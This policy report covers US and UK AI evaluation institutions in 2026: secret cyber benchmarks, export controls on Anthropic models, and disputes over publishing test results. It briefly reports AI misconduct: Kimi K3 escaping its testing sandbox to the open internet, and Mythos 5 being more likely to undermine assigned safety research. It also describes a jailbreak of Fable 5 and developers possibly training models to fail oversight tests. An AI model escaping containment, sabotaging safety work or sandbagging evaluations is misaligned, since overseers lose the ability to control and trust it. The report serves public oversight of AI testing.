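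In one test, models had to write code to exploit each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable at hacking among models that anyone can download. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

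In the other test, Kimi K3 attacked the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had used for Claude Mythos Preview. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. CAISI and AISI called their results preliminary.

AISI had published its April results on the same network, so readers can compare the models. Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best model in April, had averaged 16 steps. If the testing conditions were similar, Kimi K3 had roughly reached the level of a leading American model from a few months earlier. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July, four days after the report appeared. A developer can't recall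 a model once people have copied it, so defenders had good reason to want the findings before the release.

### The instruction to stop publishing

The Kimi K3 report was an exception when it appeared. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal had reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The pause was to last while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier and which directed NSA and other agencies to build a classified cyber benchmark.

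The Journal's sources linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI's reports could help a criminal choose a model. But AISI had already published its evaluation of Mythos Preview, and developers publish similar scores, so halting only CAISI's reports would hide little from an attacker. It would do more to prevent CAISI from contradicting a classified assessment of the same model, although nobody has given that as the reason.

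A struggle over responsibilities may also have contributed to the pause. Some officials told the Journal that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, but she did not explain the pause. CAISI expected to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

Later that month, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. In his letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he supported NSA's work on AI security but argued that open findings help the whole field of AI research. He gave the DeepSeek research as an example, because it helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked for publication "to the extent possible", which would allow CAISI to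 withhold dangerous details.

Democrats followed in August. In a letter of 3 August, five senators asked six senior officials what roles CAISI, NSA and other agencies had in evaluating AI models, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the block on CAISI's reports and to explain why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with AI companies (Khanna, 2026).

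Khanna also criticized the evaluations of Chinese models that CAISI did publish. Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to test these models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and publish the results as appropriate, but Khanna cited press reports that it had stopped publishing them. The Kimi K3 assessment is consistent with those reports because it covers only hacking. However, CAISI and AISI said they ran only selected cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

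Outsiders also found a problem that the assessment had not reported. According to Khanna's letter, security researchers testing Kimi K3 in August found that it had escaped their testing environment and reached the open internet. This gave some evidence of what the model might do without being told to attack, whereas CAISI and AISI had measured what it could do when instructed to. The researchers could run their own test because Kimi K3 was available to them, but nobody outside government and the developer could do so for the unreleased models that CAISI tests.

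### A benchmark published by a partner

In October 2026 Scale AI, a private company that builds tests of AI models for companies and governments, published a test it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test, DualChem, which has 600 chemistry questions about work with both harmless and harmful uses, such as designing or making a molecule. The partnership began in February 2025, and the government chose the test's subject.

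Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Even when models identified a possible harmful use for a question, they usually still answered it. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

These results are more useful for judging safeguards than for measuring uplift. Scale says the benchmark measures how much a model helps a novice, but a score of 67% doesn't measure how well a novice would do without the model.

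Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This secrecy has nothing to do with classified information, but it still prevents outside chemists from checking whether the questions are realistic or the marking is right. Scale also has a commercial interest in the method, which it says it could repeat in any field the government cares about. Nevertheless, DualChem is evidence that the centre's work can reach the public through a partner while the centre's own reports are on hold.

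### Closer to the White House

The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. According to Transformer, this was partly because of the White House's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre temporarily alongside his existing job.

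By mid-October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported the order in September.

The more important change was in who directed the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that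 the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who did not want to be named.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Their concern is reasonable, since Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who stopped the centre's reports and now helps run it. An informal arrangement makes such interference harder to check, because there may be no written order showing who can block a finding and on what grounds.

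Others see an advantage in being close to the president, who could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year government loan, and estimates that AISI has almost six times as much. These comparisons put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million.

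The main argument for closeness is that the centre had little influence before. Transformer reports that the centre had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted them in June, yet its evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision. A White House office could also tell NSA and the Energy Department to share their secret findings with the centre, something Lutnick cannot do. That could improve the centre's threat models even if the public saw none of them.

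Britain's experience suggests that an institute can have close ties to government leaders and still publish. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director in 2025. AISI doesn't publish everything, but it published its evaluation of Mythos Preview while governments were still deciding how to respond to the model.

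Congress could make it harder for an administration to sideline CAISI by writing the centre's duties into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would do this, let the centre's budget rise to $20 million, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. But a law that only confirmed CAISI's current work would not bring back the reports, because the centre kept testing models after it stopped publishing most of the results.

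## The classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 gives the director of NSA the main authority to decide which AI models the US government treats as dangerously good at hacking. The order directed NSA and two other agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. They were working on it when officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its own results.

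An earlier draft of the order would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before release. President Trump rejected it in May, hours before the planned signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described an earlier dispute between the spy agencies and the Commerce Department over who should do the testing, in which the administration seemed to favour the spy agencies.

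### What section 3 requires

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains all the testing rules. It gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not meet the threshold.

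The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and the defence department. Read strictly, the phrase refers to setting the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* takes it to mean that the director also makes the final decision on each model. That reading is plausible because someone has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, has a say in designing the benchmark but isn't among those the NSA director must consult.

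The order directs the agencies to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not define that phrase. Assessments are results, so a developer might learn its model's score without learning the threshold or seeing the questions. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd interpreted the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments.

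Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. The developer can also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the planned release to those partners, so the public would wait longer.

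Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or permits for new models. This limits what officials can do under the section but does not affect their powers under other laws, such as export control. Under a later clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that thinks NSA has misjudged its model therefore cannot sue under the order, though another law might give it grounds.

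### Secret questions and a secret threshold

Keeping the benchmark's questions secret protects the test, but if the threshold is also secret, outsiders can't tell what counts as dangerous. Driving examiners don't announce their questions in advance either, but learners can look up what they need to know and how many mistakes they can make.

Suppose NSA published a rule that a model is covered if it can take over an unfamiliar company network in at least half of its attempts. Even if NSA kept its test networks secret, a developer could build similar ones and predict the result fairly well. An outside expert could also argue that the 50% threshold was too lenient because attackers can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. If NSA kept the rule secret too, the expert could not make this criticism because they would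 not know the threshold.

It is also hard to keep a threshold secret if officials tell developers their results. Suppose the threshold lies on a scale from 0 to 100, and a developer has many versions of a model whose scores it can estimate with its own tests. If it asks officials about a version near the middle, the answer rules out about half of the scale. Five well-chosen questions would narrow the threshold to a range of about three points. In practice, the estimate would be less precise because the developer's tests would only resemble NSA's. Outsiders could make a similar estimate from published test scores if they knew which models were covered, so officials would have to hide that list as well to protect the threshold.

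| What officials could hide | What this protects | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | The test, from developers who would train on it | Whether the tasks are realistic |
| Threshold | How much hacking ability worries NSA | Whether the limit is too strict or too lax |
| List of covered models | The threshold, which the list would help reveal | Whether NSA treats companies alike |
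| Voluntary framework | Working arrangements with companies | What developers agree to, and who gets early access |

### How far the reasons for secrecy reach

A developer that wants to avoid the label has a reason to seek a lower score on this benchmark, whereas the usual worry with AI benchmarks is that developers will train on the questions to raise their scores. Such a developer could teach its model to fail NSA's particular tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Keeping the questions secret makes this much harder, and they don't have to be classified. Scale AI, for example, keeps the questions private in DualChem, the chemistry test it built with CAISI. NSA would also need to run the test on computers it controls, because a company that hosts its own model can read whatever testers type into it.

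This reason is weaker for the threshold. A developer that knows the limit can aim just below it, but if the test measures danger well, the government should be satisfied with that, as it is when a factory keeps its emissions under a legal limit. With a poor test, developers could lower their scores without making their models safer, but this would be difficult if they didn't know the tasks.

The other main reason for secrecy is that attackers could learn from the benchmark which abilities worry defenders and where defences are weak. A test task based on an unpatched flaw in power station equipment would show them where to look, so the NSA has good reason to classify it. They would learn almost nothing from a limit of 60% without knowing what the model has to do.

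A more detailed threshold could reveal what NSA knows. In the invented cyberattack at the start of this report, intelligence about one contact inside a monitoring company made a model fail a limit it would otherwise have passed. If NSA set a surprisingly low limit for one particular skill, a foreign agency might guess that NSA had found a weak defence against it. This is probably the best argument for a secret threshold, but it applies to limits on specific skills and wouldn't justify hiding a general description such as "can find unknown flaws in widely used software".

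Attackers can already see from published test scores which models are good at hacking, so listing the covered models already on sale would mostly confirm what people know. Naming an unreleased model is riskier, because spies would learn which company to target. If the trusted partners were named, spies would also learn who else has access.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the government should classify details that could help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. It adds that unnecessary secrecy damages the credibility of the tests.

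### A framework for invited companies

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on 4 August officials went through the finished version with a larger group that included Microsoft. The officials had no plans to publish it.

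Axios pointed out that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official replied that even when things were unclassified, the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast them to everyone." The official also said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had seen the draft.

Some of the contents leaked. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered frontier model must be closed-source (the developer doesn't let others download it), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would join the review.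 The officials encouraged companies to share models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to fix problems.

The closed-source condition is not in the order, which refers to AI models in general. The condition excludes downloadable models even if they are as good at hacking as covered ones, and even though users can strip out their safeguards. The government can do little about a downloadable model after its release, but an American developer could give officials 30 days with it beforehand. The exclusion suits the administration's wider policy. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was promoting American open-source AI at a security conference on the day the White House told companies about the exclusion.

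Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that the secrecy favours the big companies, which have read the rules. The disadvantage to smaller developers may be small for now, because many of their models are probably not advanced enough for the framework to apply. It would matter more to a company catching up with the leaders, since it couldn't tell when it was about to cross the threshold or plan its release around a month of government access.

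The framework was still unpublished in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it limited sharing with foreign governments.

### The freedom-of-information case

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. On 7 August it asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority. It asked them to hurry because the value of the records was "measured in weeks" (Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). Cairncross's office replied on 17 August without agreeing to hurry the request or giving a date, according to a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed in court. The group appealed the next day and sued on 1 September.

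By 15 September the White House science office had released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes images of the first 20. Officials had covered most of them with grey blocks. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, found almost nothing in the release except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

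Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, and the two sides reached an agreement. But on 30 October the government withheld all 30 further records it had found, which came to 60 pages. It provided an index describing each record and the grounds for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index.

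| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential business information |

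The index is more informative than the 132 pages. According to the index, the 28 messages identify partners cleared for early access to "a covered model", so the government had treated at least one model as covered. The first message was sent more than five weeks before the date on the framework, and a day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. That message may well have been about GPT-5.6, but the index doesn't name a model. The officials who wrote the index may also have applied the term "covered" in hindsight.

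The national security claim is odd because that exemption protects only properly classified information, and the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials had also gone through it with companies, whose staff could lawfully see classified parts only if they had clearances. Perhaps the staff had them, or perhaps officials showed them an unclassified version or classified the document later. The claim is also odd for the emails to AI companies, because people can't lawfully send classified information through ordinary email.

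The government says it is withholding the partners' names partly because it derived them from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the names, but it doesn't explain why the government can't release any of the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims by 6 November.

The public also can't see the government's legal reasoning. The only record the government identified on that subject is the draft order from May, which includes discussion with government lawyers. The published order relies on the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws" but doesn't name a statute. The government may not need one to make voluntary requests, but it would need legal authority to stop a developer from releasing a model.

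### NSA as judge and user

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls section 3 the most consequential part of the order for AI developers. It stresses that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA helps write the test, and its director sets the threshold and, on the common reading, decides which models cross it.

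Many regulators both set and apply standards, but they usually publish those standards, and companies can appeal their decisions. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that NSA would label models using a benchmark that a developer "can't see or contest". The order requires the director to consult other officials, who might catch an error, but they all work for the same administration. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for independent assessment.

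NSA also wants to use these models itself. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The article also cites New York Times reporting that NSA was already experimenting with a version of Mythos. NSA used it to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

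This gives NSA a reason to set the threshold low, because a lower threshold makes more models eligible for early access. It may also make NSA a better judge, since people who use a model for hacking learn what it can do. Outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger. Kosiba has said that staff would check their use of AI against surveillance law, but that assurance has little bearing on how NSA sets the threshold.

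Someone who could see the benchmark might also find a simpler problem, such as outdated tasks. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute made this point in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, saying the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance" of the benchmarks.

### Whether developers can refuse

Koopman also argued that developers can't avoid the label by declining to take part in the voluntary programme. A developer that refuses early access may keep NSA from testing its model before release, but NSA could test it afterwards by getting access as a customer. The order attaches no penalty to the label, so the label's practical effect would depend on how other officials and customers reacted.

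The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, makes the fullest case that the framework amounts to a licence. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

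OpenAI waited only 12 days for approval, and its compliance doesn't prove it was coerced. But refusing would have looked risky, because the company had just seen the government restrict a competitor's models. A legal analysis on Mondaq similarly concludes that taking part may become close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses could face national security scrutiny and reputational damage. A developer that refused and released its model without consequences would be a clearer test of whether participation is voluntary, but there is no public example of one.

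Conner accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model. He objects that secret rules would let an administration favour a friendly company or choose its political allies as trusted partners without anyone noticing. He gives no example of this happening under the framework. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) raises the same concern, though it also calls for rigorous testing of advanced models.

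The administration has answered the charge that the framework amounts to licensing mostly through the order itself, which makes the framework voluntary and rules out mandatory approval. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. Companies may avoid delays if they can fit the government's review into their own final testing. But the 30 days are supposed to come before the release to trusted partners, so a company that hadn't planned a separate stage for those partners might still have to wait.

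### When NSA lost access to Mythos 5

In late June, about three weeks into the 60 days for building the benchmark, parts of NSA lost access to Mythos 5, then one of Anthropic's most capable models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). According to Defense One, the cause was a dispute over export controls between Anthropic and the administration, which later lifted the restrictions.

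NSA would need continuing access to judge a model like this properly. A score can become out of date when the developer updates the model, or when users find better ways to direct it or connect it to hacking tools. If the threshold depends on what is "state-of-the-art", as the leaked definition suggests, NSA also has to compare each new model with the best existing ones. Losing access to one of those would make the comparison less reliable.

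The damage may have been small, since only parts of NSA lost access and the team building the benchmark may have kept theirs or had a separate arrangement for testing. Still, the episode shows that a dispute outside NSA's control can interrupt its use of a model it may have to judge. That makes Kosiba's wish for access to every model easier to defend, although the same access would help NSA's own hacking operations.

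With a public benchmark, readers could check the test date and model version to see whether a result was still current. NSA doesn't publish that information, so outsiders could not tell if it had lost access to a model and therefore based a decision on an old test.

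## The June 2026 export order on Claude models and Britain's access to new ones

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from accessing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its counterpart with stronger safeguards. This began the dispute in which parts of NSA lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models without seeing the government's full case. When the company released the next Mythos model in September, Britain's AISI had not had a chance to test it, apparently because American officials wanted their own agencies to test it first.

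### The release, the order and the shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable, which has strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse, to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, but the company says nobody told it why. When that failed, the officials turned to export law.

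The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on the Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic cut off every customer because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

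| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its letter, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff negotiate with officials in Washington |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
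| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

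Other experts doubted that the department had the authority, because export regulations do not control remote access to a model. Anthropic's customers send requests to the company's computers and don't receive a copy. Anthropic complied anyway, so no court has ruled on the argument.

### What Anthropic saw and what it disputed

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick could name the users he was worried about without giving any evidence about them.

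The government told Anthropic that it believed there was a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, for Fable 5. On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of this. Anthropic had also reviewed a demonstration and read a report that it believed was the basis of the order, which it later identified as the work of researchers at Amazon. The company therefore knew a good deal about the technical finding, but it could not be sure it was the whole reason for the shutdown.

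Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disputed how much it mattered. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models. Many of them found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no advantage over tools that were already available.

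This answers the Amazon report better than it answers the government's wider concern. A technique that unlocks one harmless ability may be a first step towards unlocking a dangerous one, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company also could not assess what Russian or Chinese intelligence officers were trying to do. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had a version with fewer safeguards. A fear that the model would reach the wrong people explains that part of the order better than a flaw in Fable's safeguards does.

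More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. They had the technical expertise to judge whether finding a few minor flaws was alarming, but as outsiders they were not well placed to judge whether a foreign agency planned to use the model.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic could have appealed within the department. The company mentioned no appeal in its statements, and its staff negotiated instead, meeting officials almost every day. The 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, but a company could still argue that an order was unconstitutional.

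### Why the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power, and an advance look at its reports on how people misuse Claude. DW reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited the company's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively.

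Lutnick wrote on X that the decision followed an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported. Neither remark shows whether the danger had fallen or the department had overestimated it. The new classifier doesn't show this either, because Anthropic still described the behaviour it blocked as routine defensive work. The company may have decided that a few more false alarms were acceptable if it could get its product back.

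The Commerce Department's own testers, at CAISI, might have been able to settle the question. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

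These statements are in tension but don't quite contradict each other. Strong safeguards might still be too weak for an exceptionally dangerous model, and CAISI's researchers may have formed their view after the order. CAISI could have cleared this up by publishing its results, but a few days before Lutnick sent his letter, officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing.

### The case for speed and the cost of an error

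There is a good argument for restricting the models first and investigating afterward. Anthropic runs them on servers it controls, so the government could stop their use within hours and restore it just as quickly. It could not take back knowledge of software flaws that a foreign agency had already found with Fable's help. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

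Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a shutdown of a few weeks costs Anthropic and its customers $300 million, and that serious misuse by a foreign agency would cost $30 billion. The shutdown is worthwhile if it prevents misuse that has more than a 1% chance of happening. Officials would not need very good evidence to believe the chance is that high. But by the same reasoning they could keep almost any advanced model off the market, since no developer can prove that the chance is below 1%. Anthropic similarly warned that the government's standard would essentially halt new releases if applied to everyone.

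Later evidence partly supports the idea of a delay. In December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model available for anyone to download since November, attacked three new simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5 (AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). The United States therefore had about five months after the release of Mythos 5 before foreign intelligence agencies could run a similar model on their own computers. A delay of a few weeks within that period could help defenders, but a permanent ban on foreign users would have achieved much less than its supporters might hope.

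The opposing argument is that nobody could have caught a mistake before the order took effect. Kessler told the committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. Cleared specialists in those departments could have seen the secret evidence, so the need to keep it from Anthropic was no reason to leave them out. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, some officials had already studied the model and reached the opposite conclusion.

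Officials would have needed only hours or days to compare a handful of models on one task. Anthropic's statement on the night of the order already said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the ability shown in the report, though the company may have had the report before the letter came and so had longer to check. Officials could then have judged whether the technical evidence justified an emergency, but not whether the intelligence about foreign users did.

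Critics also questioned the administration's motive, because it had been feuding with Anthropic for months over military uses of Claude. Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. There is no evidence that spite was the deciding factor, and a fear about foreign intelligence agencies is plausible. But the administration gave few reasons, so both explanations are difficult to rule out.

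Other developers learned little about how to avoid the same treatment. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic has since started drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools
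- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work an attacker must still do
- how easily someone could discover it

If the government had used a score like this in June, it and Anthropic could have argued about a particular number. The score would still leave out who the attackers are and how well their targets can defend themselves, the parts of the threat model the government knows most about.

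### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Before the June order, AISI had helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards. Its tests also appear in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes one of their findings, that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research it was assigned. The order still covered British testers, as it did all other foreigners.

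AISI was using Mythos 5 again by August, but it had no access to the next model, Mythos 5.1, before Anthropic released it on 1 September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times's report that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. The newspaper also reported concern in Whitehall and at AISI, and said British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist to stay in line with the Trump administration.

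Anthropic has not given a full explanation. In its launch announcement, it said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. This suggests that Anthropic could not choose its foreign partners alone. CNBC had reported in July that the government would have to approve the lists of organisations that get such models, although a White House official told CNBC that companies took part voluntarily (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

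On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models. The official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 and two new GPT-6 models among those affected, all released two days before the report.

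The British government avoided a public quarrel. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with the industry, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. The spokesperson added that no country could tackle these risks alone. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

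American agencies can test a model first and still leave time for an ally. They could spend two weeks with it and then give AISI two weeks before the launch. But if they take a month and the company releases the model the next day, AISI can't test it before launch. GPT-6 Astra may have followed the first pattern and Mythos 5.1 the second, though neither company has published the dates on which each government got its model.

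The loss to AISI was also limited. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards, went on general release the same day. British testers could examine its safeguards as ordinary customers, but they could not measure its full hacking ability because the safeguards would block many of their tests.

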